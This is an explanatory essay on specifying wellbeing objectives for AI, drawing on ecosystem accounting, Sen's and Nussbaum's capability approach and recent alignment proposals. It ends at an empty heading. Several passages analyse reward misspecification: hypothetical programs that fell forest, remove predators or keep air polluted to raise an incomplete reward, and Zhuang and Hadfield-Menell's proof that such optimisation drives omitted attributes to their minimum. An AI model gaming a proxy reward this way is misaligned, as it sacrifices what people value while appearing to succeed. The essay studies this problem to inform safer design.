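# Writing wellbeing objectives for AI: lessons from ecosystem service valuation and capability indices

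## What ecosystem accounts, capability indices and wellbeing objectives are

To judge or train an AI system by whether it makes lives go better, someone first has to write down what it means for a life to go well. The result is a flourishing schema, an explicit model of the conditions under which a being does well. It lists dimensions, such as health or friendship, with at least one indicator for each, such as life expectancy for health. Some schemas add a rule for combining the indicators into a single score. Every part involves a choice. If the list omits friendship, a lonely person can score as high as a sociable one, and if the rule averages health with income, a pay rise can offset an illness in the score.

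AI researchers began writing wellbeing objectives recently, but statisticians, economists and philosophers have worked on the same task for decades, in two traditions that mostly ignore AI. Ecosystem accountants list what nature contributes to people, measure it and sometimes price it. Development economists build indices of how people live, of which the Human Development Index is the best known.

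### A woodland in five accounts

In March 2021 the United Nations adopted the System of Environmental-Economic Accounting, Ecosystem Accounting (SEEA EA). Its central term is the ecosystem service, a contribution of an ecosystem to benefits that people use, such as timber, flood protection or a place to walk. The manual's worked example is SEEALand, an invented territory of 250 hectares, 40 of them deciduous forest. Five linked accounts describe that forest over 2020. The flows in the table are the yearly amounts that the accountants expect at each date.

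| Account | Start of 2020 | End of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Extent | 40 hectares | 38 hectares |
| Condition (index from 0 to 1) | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Physical flow: wood | 150 m³ | 120 m³ |
| Physical flow: carbon dioxide | 160 tonnes | 125 tonnes |
| Physical flow: recreation | 1,600 visits | 1,450 visits |
| Monetary flow, per year | $21,000 | $18,300 |
| Asset value | $905,065 | $788,700 |

Extent is simply area. During the year, farmers turn two hectares of the forest into cropland.

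Condition is the quality of the forest that remains. The accountants take seven measurements of it, including tree cover, the number of tree species and the carbon in the soil. They rescale each one between a lower and an upper reference level, where the upper level represents a forest in its natural state, so each indicator equals (observed value − lower level) ÷ (upper level − lower level). They then sort the seven indicators into six classes and give each class equal weight. The class for chemical state has two indicators, so each counts for a twelfth of the index, while species richness has its own class and counts for a sixth. These weights depend on how the indicators are classified, not on ecology. The index falls over the year mainly because clearance has broken up the forest and thinned its cover. The manual advises against averaging the index across the whole territory, because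 the accountants compare forest with a natural state and cropland with a managed one.

The physical flow account records what people get from the forest, such as cubic metres of wood, tonnes of carbon dioxide and visits. It includes a service only if some household, business or government uses it. The condition account therefore comes closer to describing the forest itself, while the service accounts describe how people use it.

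The accountants calculate the monetary flow by multiplying each quantity by an exchange value, the price at which people trade the good or would trade it if a market existed. For wood, they use the actual price that loggers pay for standing trees. For carbon, they usually take a price from emissions trading or from estimates of the damage that a tonne causes, and for recreation they base the price on what visitors spend on travel. At $60 per cubic metre, $25 per tonne and $5 per visit, the forest yields $9,000 + $4,000 + $8,000 = $21,000 a year.

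The asset value is a stock calculated from this yearly flow. The accountants assume that the same $21,000 arrives every year for 100 years and discount later years at 2 per cent, so the payment in year *t* counts as $21,000 ÷ 1.02^*t*. The hundred terms add up to about 43.1 times the yearly flow, or $905,065. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, the same yearly flow would give an asset value of only about $515,000.

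By the end of the year the forest has lost 5 per cent of its area, about 9 per cent of its condition score and 13 per cent of its asset value. The example also assumes that the expected price of wood rises to $65, partly because demand grows and partly because regulators restrict supply, and that the price of carbon rises to $26. At the old prices the reduced flows would be worth only about $757,000, so the higher prices offset some $31,000 of the loss. Readers need the full asset account, which lists such revaluations on a separate line, to distinguish the effect of prices from the effect of reduced flows.

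The UN Statistical Commission made only the system's chapters on the framework and the physical accounts an international standard. It classed the valuation chapters as principles and recommendations. Exchange values leave out part of what people gain. A walker who would have paid $20 for a visit priced at $5 adds $5 to the account, and someone who never visits but is glad the wood exists adds nothing. The United Nations therefore warns against reading the totals as a complete value of nature, and recommends that countries publish the physical data alongside any monetary figures. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* page describes monetary valuation as an optional feature of the accounts.

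Economists use the term natural capital for nature seen as a stock of assets that yields services over time. *Natural capital*, an issue paper by Femia, Grammatikopoulou and colleagues for an expert group on environmental accounting, argues that the concept can be separated from pricing, although the phrase seems to imply a price. South Africa's accountants always measure in biophysical terms and convert to rand only where that is useful. The economist E. F. Schumacher, who helped popularise the term in the 1970s, thought that pricing nature was absurd.

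Governments differ on this point in practice. In the United Kingdom, the Office for National Statistics compiles the whole chain for the country's woodlands, from extent to asset value. The European Union has made only the physical part compulsory. Its *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) obliges member states to report extent, condition and the physical flows of seven services. The regulation entered into force on 26 December 2024, according to the European Parliament's *European environmental economic accounts* (2024). For woodland condition, states must report tree cover density, an index of common forest birds and the volume of dead wood, which is a habitat for beetles and fungi. They report the services in units such as tonnes of fine particles that vegetation removes from the air, or degrees by which it cools cities on hot days. The first data, for 2024,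 are due by the end of 2026, though the Commission can grant a state up to two more years.

These duties do not include monetary ecosystem accounts. The regulation gave Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, 18 months to assess whether such accounts are feasible, and leaves the Commission free to propose them afterwards. The same law's forestry module does require the value of standing timber in national currency, but timber has a market price. Legislators postponed the decision on valuing services that lack one, such as clean air and shade.

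### Capabilities and the Human Development Index

Ecosystem accounts record benefits but not what those benefits do for people's lives. For example, they can show that 1,600 visits took place, but not how the visits affected anyone's life. The capability approach starts with people's lives.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced the capability approach in a 1979 lecture, "Equality of What?", and developed it over the following decades as an alternative to two common measures of how people fare, income and reported satisfaction. Sen argued that income is misleading because people differ in what they can do with it. Someone who needs a wheelchair, for example, gets less mobility from the same salary. He argued that reported satisfaction is also misleading because people adjust to hardship, so a woman who gave up on schooling long ago may report no lack of it.

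Sen proposed looking at functionings and capabilities instead. A functioning is something a person actually is or does, such as being well nourished or taking part in village life. A capability is the real freedom to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person chooses it. Sen's standard illustration compares a person who is fasting with a person who is starving. Both are undernourished, so a survey of functionings would class them together, but the person who is fasting could eat and the other could not. To record that difference, an observer needs to know what options people had but didn't take, which are much harder to observe than what they ate.

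The approach does not by itself determine which capabilities belong in a schema. Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher who worked with Sen in the 1980s, proposed ten: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; living in relation to other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment. Nussbaum holds that a just society owes every citizen a minimum level of each, and that it cannot justify a shortfall in one by providing plenty of another. Sen declined to endorse any fixed list. He accepted that a health ministry or an economist studying famine needs a list, but argued that the right one depends on its purpose and on public discussion among the people it concerns. In his view, a theorist who settles the list once for everybody takes that discussion away from them.

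This disagreement applies to AI with little change. A developer whose product reaches users in a hundred countries has to write down some objectives, which is a reason to want a list like Nussbaum's. Sen's objection then becomes a question about who discussed the list before the developer adopted it.

The Human Development Index came out of a compromise of this sort. The United Nations Development Programme published it in 1990 in the first *Human Development Report*, directed by the Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq. The index has three dimensions: a long life, measured by life expectancy at birth; knowledge, measured by adult literacy in the first edition and years of schooling in later ones; and a decent standard of living, measured by average income adjusted for local prices. A formula combines them into one number per country. Sen, who helped to design the index, later recalled that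 he had resisted such a crude summary. Haq replied that only a number as crude as gross national product had a chance of displacing it. The index is thus a schema in the full sense, with dimensions, indicators and a combining rule. Its makers knew how much it left out, but they wanted it to draw politicians' attention to schools and clinics.

### Objectives, rewards and proxies

An AI developer may instead want a schema to define an objective, which is the quantity that developers train or instruct a system to increase. Training a modern AI system means adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers, a little at a time, so that the system does better on some measure. In reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, developers supply the objective as a reward. The system acts, a program returns a number, and the training procedure makes actions that received high numbers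 more likely. For chatbots, the number often comes from people's judgements. Raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answer raters will prefer, then use its prediction as the reward.

The reward is almost always a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what matters. Raters' approval is a proxy for help, and years of schooling are a proxy for knowledge. A proxy causes little trouble as long as it rises and falls with the thing it stands for. Goodhart's law is the observation that the two tend to stop moving together once the proxy becomes a target. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, made the point in 1975 about monetary policy, where statistical relations that had held for years broke down when officials tried to use them to guide policy.

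SEEALand's forest shows how this could happen. Suppose a company trains a program to manage the forest and rewards it according to the yearly monetary flow, counting wood by the volume felled. Felling another 150 cubic metres adds $9,000 to the year's reward. The felling may ruin paths and keep walkers away, but losing all 1,600 visits would subtract only $8,000. The condition account would record the damage, but it is not part of the reward. If the company rewarded the asset value instead, the program would manage the forest well only to the extent that the hundred-year forecast behind that value was right.

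A milder version of the problem can arise without such a gap in the accounts. Suppose each possible plan's score equals its true worth plus a random error, and that worth and error are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread. A plan that scores 10 points above average is then, on average, only 5 points better than average, and the other 5 points are error. A program that searches through more plans will find higher scores, but on average half of each additional point will be error. Unlike the felled forest, the chosen plan is still better on average than a random one.

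A schema that informs a decision works differently from one that a system maximises, even if their wording is identical. A forester who reads the accounts knows things that are not in them, and can look at the $9,000 and decide against it. Omissions do limited harm when a reader can fill them in this way. A system trained to raise the score is not rewarded for filling them in, and if sacrificing something outside the schema raises the score, training will tend to find a way to do it. The ecosystem accountants designed for readers, keeping five accounts separate and asking countries to publish hectares alongside dollars.

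In AI development, however, measuring can easily turn into optimising. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring method, gives developers information when they first run it. Once they use the scores to choose between versions of a model, they are optimising for the benchmark, whether or not it is used in training.

### The call for positive alignment

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI systems work from a model of flourishing. Sixteen people wrote it, including some at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which build leading models, and others at several universities. Their involvement does not commit their employers to the proposal, but it does give the proposal support close to where developers make training decisions.

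Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and goals. The paper argues that most of this effort has gone into preventing harm. Positive alignment would add systems that "actively support human and ecological flourishing" while remaining safe and cooperative. Under the paper's definition, this support must allow for different ideas of a good life and suit the situation, many legitimate bodies must share the oversight, and people must decide for themselves what kind of flourishing to pursue. The paper calls for AI that can "explicitly understand, model, and enhance" both human and ecological flourishing.

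One argument for an explicit schema is that current practice has gaps. A system can respect every prohibition and still serve its users badly. Training on people's preferences does not fix this, because users may prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to an understanding of the problem. Safety rules also contain values that nobody has declared. For example, a chatbot that refuses to help with a bomb may readily help to optimise a factory farm. An explicit schema would at least put such values in writing, so that critics could dispute them.

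Laukkonen and colleagues also suggest that a positive target might prevent faults such as flattery from arising, whereas developers now patch them one by one. They support this possibility with an analogy to psychology, where exercises meant to build wellbeing have also reduced psychiatric symptoms, but findings about patients are weak evidence about neural networks.

The same paper warns that designers who set out to promote flourishing can build in hidden beliefs about the good life, push users towards a narrow set of values and justify this as benevolence. It therefore objects to systems that treat wellbeing "as a single objective to maximize", although that is the most obvious way to carry out its own programme. It prefers to let users authorise a system to hold them to goals they choose, while users who only want their instructions followed can have that instead. This is close to Sen's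 position on lists of capabilities, except that individual users make the choice rather than the public.

It is less clear how the programme avoids the single objective once training begins. One suggestion is to give traits such as honesty and helpfulness separate reward models instead of combining them into one number, which helps with diagnosis. But when one answer is more honest and another more comforting, training has to favour one of them, so it applies some weighting even if nobody wrote one down. Since data on people's lives over years are slow to collect, Laukkonen and colleagues also propose using short-term changes in a user's sense of autonomy, competence and connection to others as proxies for later wellbeing. This would give developers faster feedback, but Goodhart's law does the most damage when feedback on a proxy is fast.

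A more promising idea in the paper is to count a success only when the user finishes the task and also gains the skill to do it alone next time. In Sen's terms, this moves beyond measuring functioning towards measuring capability. The other effects the paper proposes to track, including mood, loneliness and resilience, also concern the user. None of them measures the state of ecosystems, although the definition includes ecological flourishing.

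## Deciding whose flourishing counts

Laukkonen and colleagues propose to track effects on the person using the AI system, such as changes in mood and loneliness. This choice determines whose flourishing counts before any measurement takes place. Better indicators and fairer weights cannot reverse it later, because they apply only to the beings already included.

In ecosystem accounting, for example, no entry records whether a laying hen can stretch her wings. The SEEA EA manual, from the United Nations Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA), lists livestock as a source of meat, milk, eggs, wool and leather. Accountants who follow it try to isolate what the ecosystem contributed to the eggs. The accounts therefore reflect a hen that forages in a meadow to some extent, but barely reflect a caged hen, because her grain counts as a crop in the field where it grew and her shed has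 little connection with any ecosystem. For cattle at pasture, accountants preferably record the grass and leave out the animals, to avoid counting the same contribution twice.

The gap follows from the purpose of the accounts. They extend national accounts, so only people and their organisations can appear as users. Affection for wildlife is recorded on a separate line, as the wellbeing that people get from knowing that a species exists. UN DESA acknowledges this human-centred focus, and points out that the extent and condition accounts can also inform people who value nature for its own sake. But those accounts describe habitats, so they are more useful for protecting marshes than for protecting hens. FARM-D's *Ecosystem services assessment in livestock agroecosystems* takes the human-centred focus further. It presents the services of livestock as benefits to human wellbeing, and mentions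 animal welfare as one of the public concerns that tend to overshadow them.

### Instrumental, relational and intrinsic value

The Values Assessment from IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity research for policymakers, sorts the reasons why nature matters into three kinds of value (Pascual, Balvanera and colleagues, 2022, *Summary for policymakers of the methodological assessment regarding the diverse conceptualization*). Things have instrumental value when they are a means to an end, as a river is when people eat its fish. Relational value lies in the meaning of people's relationships with nature, or with each other through nature, such as care for a place or a sense of belonging to it. Intrinsic value is expressed without reference to people as valuers, and the examples given are habitats and species worth protecting as ends in themselves.

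Of the valuation studies that IPBES reviewed, 74 per cent focused on instrumental values, 20 per cent on intrinsic values and 6 per cent on relational values.

Relational and intrinsic value, the two neglected kinds, both fail to capture the hen's flourishing. Relational value depends on a person's relationship with something, so it includes a farmer's fondness for the hen but not the hen's fear. Intrinsic value doesn't depend on a person, but it isn't the same as flourishing. Someone might think a limestone cliff worth protecting for its own sake without supposing that the cliff's life is going well. To include a being in a flourishing schema, an author must also judge that it has a life that can go better or worse for it.

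Counting nature for its own sake can also create new conflicts between beneficiaries and harm people whom the schema was supposed to include. Pascual and colleagues report that conservationists have often favoured the intrinsic value of biodiversity over the needs of indigenous peoples, and that restricting access to protected areas can undermine local livelihoods.

### From services to contributions

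In 2018, Díaz, Pascual and colleagues proposed in *An inclusive approach to assess nature's contributions to people* that IPBES replace the term "ecosystem services" with "nature's contributions to people". They thought that narrow economic methods had come to dominate work on ecosystem services and had put off many social scientists and indigenous communities.

The new term covers harms, such as disease and attacks by predators, as well as benefits. Culture, previously one category of service among others, is now treated as shaping all of them. Food, for example, provides nutrition and also carries meaning. Assessors can use a general scheme of 18 overlapping categories or work within a community's own way of dividing up the world. A community's scheme may start from a sacred tree or from fishing, and may treat people and other beings as kin with duties to each other.

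Specialists in ecosystem services objected at once. In *Five reasons why the Science publication "Assessing nature's contributions to people"* (2018), Leon Braat, who edited the field's main journal, complained that "nature's contributions to people" was an old plain-language explanation of ecosystem services, and that over half of the journal's 650 or so papers already dealt with social questions. Braat added that Díaz and colleagues had no evidence that their wording would lead to better policy. This last point is fair, although Braat was defending a journal. Díaz and colleagues predicted that their wording would bring greater legitimacy and influence but tested neither, and IPBES later found that fewer than 5 per cent of published valuation studies report any use in policy decisions. *Ecosystem services are inclusive and deliver multiple values* (Maes, Burkhard and Geneletti, 2018) also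 defended the older concept.

In a commentary on the change, Kenter (2018) made the objection most relevant to whose flourishing counts, that the term still describes benefits flowing one way, from nature to people. It leaves out what people do for nature, such as the herding and coppicing on which many species depend. It also has no obvious room for rights, which, unlike contributions, don't serve some further end. Kenter wanted IPBES to focus instead on people's plural values and to ask how people live from, in and with nature. The 2022 assessment uses those three phrases and adds a fourth, living *as* nature, for people who regard a river as family.

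Under Kenter's remedy, the belief that fish have a right to thrive can be considered, but only if someone who holds it is invited to the consultation. Díaz and colleagues define contributions by their effect on people's quality of life, so a hen's wellbeing still counts only if it affects people.

### Nussbaum's capabilities for animals

Under Martha Nussbaum's proposal, a hen's flourishing counts for its own sake. Nussbaum extended the capability approach to other animals in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), and at greater length in *Justice for Animals* (2023). She starts from the premise that each animal strives to live the kind of life characteristic of its species, and that people do it an injustice when they wrongfully block that striving.

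Nussbaum contrasts her view with two rivals. One ranks animals by how closely they resemble humans, which helps chimpanzees but does little for hens. The other is the utilitarian view that only pleasure and pain matter. She agrees that pain matters a great deal, but argues that an animal born in a cage may not feel the lack of things it has never known. Sen had made the same point about people who adjust to hardship.

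The ten headings of Nussbaum's list for humans carry over to other animals, but what goes under each heading has to come from the life of the animal. Affiliation for an elephant means a herd, while a more solitary animal may need distance from its own kind. A list for hens would include dust-bathing, perching and a secluded place to lay. People who have studied a species closely would have to write its list, since the animals cannot take part in the public discussion that Sen thought essential. Nussbaum includes only animals that have some point of view on the world, meaning that they perceive, want things and move to get them. As she reads the science, this includes mammals, birds and most fish and excludes plants, and she doubts that it includes most insects.

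Predation is the hard case for extending Nussbaum's capabilities approach to animals. For humans, she sets a minimum level for each capability, and no gain elsewhere justifies leaving someone below it. A society that falls short can at least aim to bring all its citizens above every minimum. No arrangement of a forest could do that for both the lynx and the hare, because the lynx's capabilities include hunting and the hare's include not being killed.

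Nussbaum first replies that a tiger needs to use its predatory powers, which may not require a victim. She cites the Bronx Zoo, which gave a tiger a heavy ball on a rope in place of live prey. This answer works reasonably well for zoos but is impractical for wild tigers. She argues that violence in the wild still concerns us, because a gazelle's death is as bad for the gazelle whether a tiger or a human causes it. Yet she does not recommend that people protect gazelles from tigers in general, because we know too little to do it without causing worse harm, for instance by letting prey multiply until they starve.

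Not knowing how to intervene safely in predation is a reason to wait, but only until people learn how. The philosopher Jeff McMahan argued in 2010 that if people could phase out carnivorous species without ecological disaster, they would have reason to do so. Many conservationists would consider the loss of those species a disaster in itself. Anyone who writes Nussbaum's lists of capabilities into an AI system's objective has to settle this question, which a book can leave open. A system rewarded for the number of animals above their minimum capability thresholds would have an incentive to remove predators such as the lynx, unless someone had written down why it should not.

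### Can a marsh do well or badly?

Conservationists who object to removing the lynx usually care about the forest, or about lynxes as a species. Nussbaum thinks that justice is owed only to individuals. The extinction of a species may be a great scientific or aesthetic loss, but in her view it is unjust only because of what happens to the individual animals.

The opposing tradition goes back to the American forester Aldo Leopold, who proposed in *A Sand County Almanac* (1949) that an action is right when it tends to preserve the integrity, stability and beauty of the biotic community. The two views lead to different decisions in practice. Since 2005 British authorities have shot thousands of healthy ruddy ducks, an American species, because the birds were flying to Spain and interbreeding with the endangered white-headed duck. Interbreeding threatens the white-headed duck as a distinct species,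 though it does not obviously hurt any individual duck. Tom Regan, a philosopher of animal rights, called the readiness to sacrifice individuals for the biotic community "environmental fascism".

Philosophers disagree about whether a species or an ecosystem can be a beneficiary. Holmes Rolston argued that a species is a historical lineage that maintains a form of life over thousands of generations, so extinction kills something beyond the last few animals. Harley Cahen replied in a 1988 paper on ecosystems by distinguishing goals from by-products. A mammal that shivers in the cold has mechanisms that evolved because they kept its ancestors alive, so it makes sense to say that warmth is good for it. A marsh may also return to its earlier state after a flood, but its recovery is a side effect of each reed and insect pursuing its own survival. Ecosystems do not reproduce and compete in a way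 that would normally let natural selection shape them as units.

Some tightly bound communities, such as corals and the algae inside them, are borderline cases. For most marshes and forests, Cahen's argument seems stronger, and the condition index for SEEALand's forest fits it. The index measures the forest's distance from reference levels that people chose, so a low score does not show that things are going badly *for* the forest. An author who accepts this can still protect ecosystems by setting a limit on their loss, without claiming that they flourish.

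### Draining a wetland for housing

Suppose a town council is considering whether to drain a 20-hectare marsh and build 500 homes there.

If only people count, the council weighs the homes against what the marsh does for residents, such as holding back floodwater and giving them somewhere to walk. The answer depends on which people the council considers, since the future occupants of the homes gain and households downstream may flood. It also depends on whether anyone has measured the flood protection. The Office of the Chief Science Advisor of Canada's *Improving Natural Capital Accounting in Canada* (2025) reports that accounts represent flood-regulating wetlands less consistently than assets with market prices, such as timber, and that national data on wetlands remain patchy. The council could therefore approve the homes when, even by its own human-centred standard, it should not. If engineers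 can build a basin that holds the same water, though, much of the case for keeping the marsh disappears. The marsh may still have relational value, for example to families who have cut reeds there for generations or who hold the place sacred. When no common measure exists for such losses, Pascual and colleagues advise decision-makers to discuss them with the people affected.

A council that counts every sentient individual has to consider what happens to the frogs, fish and nesting birds. Season and method matter, since draining in spring would kill young birds in the nest. The builders could catch animals and move them to another marsh, if one has room. People who count sentient individuals disagree about how to judge the remaining effects. A common frog lays a thousand eggs or more, and most of the tadpoles die within weeks. Someone who adds up welfare and thinks these short lives contain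 more suffering than pleasure could count the drainage as a gain. Nussbaum does not add up welfare this way, and on her view the council owes something to each animal living in the marsh. That leaves unclear how much weight to give the loss of all later generations.

If a council counts the ecosystem itself, losing the marsh is the harm, and moving the frogs does not repair it. The usual remedy is to restore a similar wetland elsewhere, and Pascual and colleagues use hectares lost and hectares restored as an example of values that people can compare directly. Yet a restored marsh in another valley does not help the households that now flood or the fish that died in the first marsh. A rule of "no net loss of wetland" therefore meets only the ecosystem standard. An AI planning assistant told to maximise wellbeing would have to adopt one of these standards, possibly without the council ever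 learning which one.

### Where AI proposals draw the line

Laukkonen and colleagues aim at ecological as well as human flourishing, but they use research about people to explain what flourishing is, listing health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships. An ecosystem can have none of these except perhaps health, in a loose sense. They do not define ecological flourishing separately, so a developer would not know whether to protect individual animals, species or the services that people receive from ecosystems. They also list the moral status of "strange new minds" among the issues that positive alignment will need to address, leaving open whether AI systems themselves could be beneficiaries. Some other proposals would reward AI systems for widening people's options, and these count only humans.

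*Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) makes the most explicit attempt to include nature. One of its six dimensions is planetary wellbeing, defined as the ability of ecosystems to withstand damage and renew themselves well enough to support "human and non-human life", now and in later generations. By including non-human life, the definition goes beyond usefulness to people. The suggested indicators include biodiversity, species viability and forest health, along with clearly human-centred ones such as access to green space. None of them concerns the welfare of individual animals.

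The formula further limits how nature and animals can count. Ruan and colleagues write total flourishing as F = Σ ωᵢFᵢ, where Fᵢ is the flourishing of entity *i* and ωᵢ is its weight. Planetary wellbeing is one component of each Fᵢ, within what they call human flourishing, so nature counts as part of how well a person's life is going. A hen could be included only as a separate entity, and she would then need a score for financial wellbeing because that is also a component of Fᵢ.

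Ruan and colleagues add a safeguard that an AI project should ordinarily go ahead only if no important dimension falls below an agreed threshold and no substantially affected group of stakeholders suffers an unacceptable loss. This could help ecosystems, since a strict planetary threshold might save the marsh even if the homes raised the total. The condition on stakeholder losses would cover animals only if they qualified as stakeholders, and the groups in the worked example are workers, customers and communities.

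They also hold that human and natural flourishing are "not competing objectives, but mutually dependent conditions" for civilisation in the long run. That may be true of the planet over centuries, but it is much less true of a 20-hectare marsh this year. UN DESA notes that larger harvests from an ecosystem are likely to come with declining biodiversity.

Planetary health and animal welfare can also conflict. Suppose an AI system advises a country to replace beef with chicken. Emissions and land use fall, so the planetary score rises. But one beef carcass yields as much meat as more than a hundred chickens, which means far more animals spend their lives in sheds. An indicator of species viability would not show this harm, because chickens are the most numerous birds on Earth.

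## Listing what matters, and what happens to what the list leaves out

Once an author has decided whose lives count, the next task is to list what matters to them. The United Kingdom's Office for National Statistics does this for the whole country every year. Its *UK natural capital accounts* (2025), released on 5 December 2025, cover 16 services. The office values these services at £41 billion for 2023 and the natural assets that supply them at £1.6 trillion.

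| Type of service | What the accounts cover |
|---|---|
| Goods that people harvest or extract | Crops and grazing; fish; timber; woodfuel; water; renewable electricity; coal; oil and gas; minerals and metals |
| Regulation of the environment | Removal of air pollution; uptake of greenhouse gases; noise reduction; cooling of towns on hot days |
| Recreation and culture | Spending on visits; health benefits of visits; higher prices for homes near green space or water |

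Spending on recreation and tourism is the largest yearly entry, at £10 billion. The largest asset is the health benefit of recreation, at £508 billion, or nearly a third of the total. The statisticians estimate it by using surveys to count the people who spend at least two hours a week in nature (19.9 million in 2023) and then valuing the improvement in their health.

The Office for National Statistics leaves flood protection out of its national accounts, for woods as well as for marshes. It acknowledges the omission and calls its total a "partial or minimum valuation". Yet an estimate exists for at least one habitat. *A £382 billion asset* (2024), a trade-press article in Landscape & Amenity, reports that the office's woodland accounts of that year, published 18 months before the national accounts, included flood prevention in their £382 billion total.

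The UK's statisticians chose to include coal, oil and gas in the list, although the United Nations' manual leaves non-living resources out of ecosystem accounts. Non-living services fell in value from £32 billion in 2022 to £7 billion in 2023, largely because high energy prices had inflated the earlier figure. That drop equals more than half of the 2023 total for all 16 services, so the change in the headline total reflected the gas market more than the countryside.

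The statisticians also had to decide whether to list harms. In 2023 the country's forests took up a net 18 million tonnes of greenhouse gases, but peatland, much of it degraded, emitted 15 million. Emissions from other land turned the overall balance into a net emission of 1 million tonnes, which the office records as minus £330 million. (Water also has a negative value, but that comes from the pricing method.) Under the UN's guidance the greenhouse gas entry would be zero, and the damage would disappear from the total. The office's word "minimum" is also slightly too strong, because it holds only if everything missing is a benefit, and the accounts leave out harms such as hay fever and ticks.

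### Why services go missing

Accountants leave a service out for want of data, a market or an agreed method, and often for more than one of these reasons.

The most obvious problem is data. In 2024, the Office of the Chief Science Advisor of Canada brought together 23 specialists to discuss the gaps. It found that grasslands, coasts and seas lack consistent national mapping over long periods. Data on soil health and the mix of species exist, but accountants have not yet systematically included them in the accounts. A service can also be listed without being measured regularly. The UK's noise figure comes from a single year, 2014, and the Office for National Statistics carries it forward unchanged, so the loss of roadside hedges would not affect it until someone repeated the study.

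Benefits that have no market are harder to value. To price flood protection, accountants have to estimate how high the water would have risen without the marsh, which houses it would have reached and what the repairs would have cost. The Canadian office reports that benefits such as better mental health from time in nature are largely absent from the accounts because they are difficult to capture using exchange values.

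Some values have no agreed measure. A sacred site and a city park may both contribute to wellbeing, but one indicator may not suit both. Indigenous communities' ties to a place are even harder to record, because they depend on how rivers, animals and land relate to each other and on who governs them. A community can fare worse after losing access to a forest even if the forest itself is unchanged, and a table with one row per asset cannot record that loss.

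The services most likely to be missing are therefore those that work in the background, such as flood protection, while nine of the UK's 16 services are goods that people harvest or extract. Suppose a floodplain provides £100,000 a year in recorded recreation and saves households downstream £400,000 in flood damage, while the same land drained for crops would yield £300,000. In accounts that omit flood protection, the drained land looks three times as valuable as the floodplain, although draining it would lose the community £200,000 a year. Random gaps would also make the total too low, but they would distort comparisons between plans in both directions about equally often, whereas these errors nearly always favour extraction.

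Accountants can put the missing values in supplementary tables, but the Canadian specialists worried that decision-makers would then treat them as less important. Some conservationists want to depend less on accounts. Jachmann and Scanlon (2024), in *How natural capital accounting frameworks fail ecosystem services*, criticise the UN system for requiring hard data and relying on monetary valuation. They also fear that it is becoming too complicated and slow, and argue that protecting nature should not have to wait for it. Filling the gaps would make the accounts even more complicated, so fixing one problem would worsen the other. A government can still take their advice and protect a marsh that has no figure attached, but if an AI system learns only from a numerical reward, a marsh without a figure has no effect on its training.

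### A blank in a report is a zero in a target

Like the forester in SEEALand, a council officer can make up for a gap in the accounts. If they leave out flood protection, the officer can ask a hydrologist about it. A program that maximises the accounts' total values flood protection at zero, so it will give up any amount of it for one more pound of timber.

Several oddities in the UK accounts do little harm to a careful reader but would matter a great deal if the accounts were used to reward an AI program. Because the noise figure is fixed, a program could cut down the trees that shield a housing estate from a motorway without lowering that figure. Under the UN's rule for greenhouse gases, it could drain a bog that already emits more than it absorbs, and the entry would stay at zero. The air pollution entry is a worse problem because it counts the pollution that plants remove, but not clean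 air itself. The office points out that when society pollutes less, trees have less to remove and the recorded value falls, even though most people would call this an improvement. A program rewarded on that value would have a reason to keep the air polluted.

Mistakes persist in a similar way. In August 2026 the office announced that a supplier's faulty data had affected its figures for recreation and tourism spending. It judged the effect minor and decided not to correct the 2025 edition, because the work might delay the next one, planned for November. This was sensible for readers, because a notice at the front of the bulletin warns them, but the warning would be missing from the data of a program trained on the table alone.

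None of this requires anyone to cheat, which is a separate problem. It follows from maximising an incomplete list.

### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out when an incomplete list becomes harmful. They call any designer "the human" and any AI system "the robot."

The world has *L* attributes that the human cares about, and a state *s* = (*s*₁, …, *s*_L) gives the amount of each. Utility *U*(*s*) measures how good the state is for the human and rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so only states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 are possible, where *C* also rises with every attribute. Raising one attribute therefore leaves less room to raise the others. Each attribute *i* has a lowest possible value, *b*ᵢ.

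The human cannot write down all *L* attributes and gives the robot a reward that depends on only *J* of them (*J* < *L*). The robot changes the world gradually, always within the resource limit, until the reward is as high as it can go.

By Theorem 1, if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the reward is at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the reward includes. That would raise the reward, so the state would not be final. The robot need not dislike the omitted attribute or even have any information about it.

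That may not be a disaster, since the minimum might be tolerable. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which it is one. If the set of possible states with utility of at least *u* is compact for every *u*, then an incomplete reward can make the human worse off without limit. For any *u*, however low, any continuous reward that rises with each attribute it includes, and any omitted attribute *k*, there is a threshold *B* such that if the attribute's minimum *b*ₖ is below *B*, full optimisation brings utility down to *u* or lower. Compactness is also necessary for this guarantee.

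A compact set contains its boundary and does not stretch to infinity. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Someone who cares only about the combined balance of two bank accounts does not meet this condition, because they are no worse off however much money moves from one account to the other. Most things that people value are not like this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns are enough to meet the condition, given two technical assumptions: the attributes' contributions to utility and to resource use add up, and the resources needed for a little more of any attribute never shrink towards zero.

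The main step in the proof of Theorem 2 resembles the proof of Theorem 1. Because the set of possible states with utility of at least *u* is compact, one of those states has the highest reward. If an omitted attribute can still fall in that state, the robot can gain more reward by lowering it. The states with the highest reward overall therefore have utility below *u*, and the robot ends up in one of them.

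### Four attributes and a fixed budget

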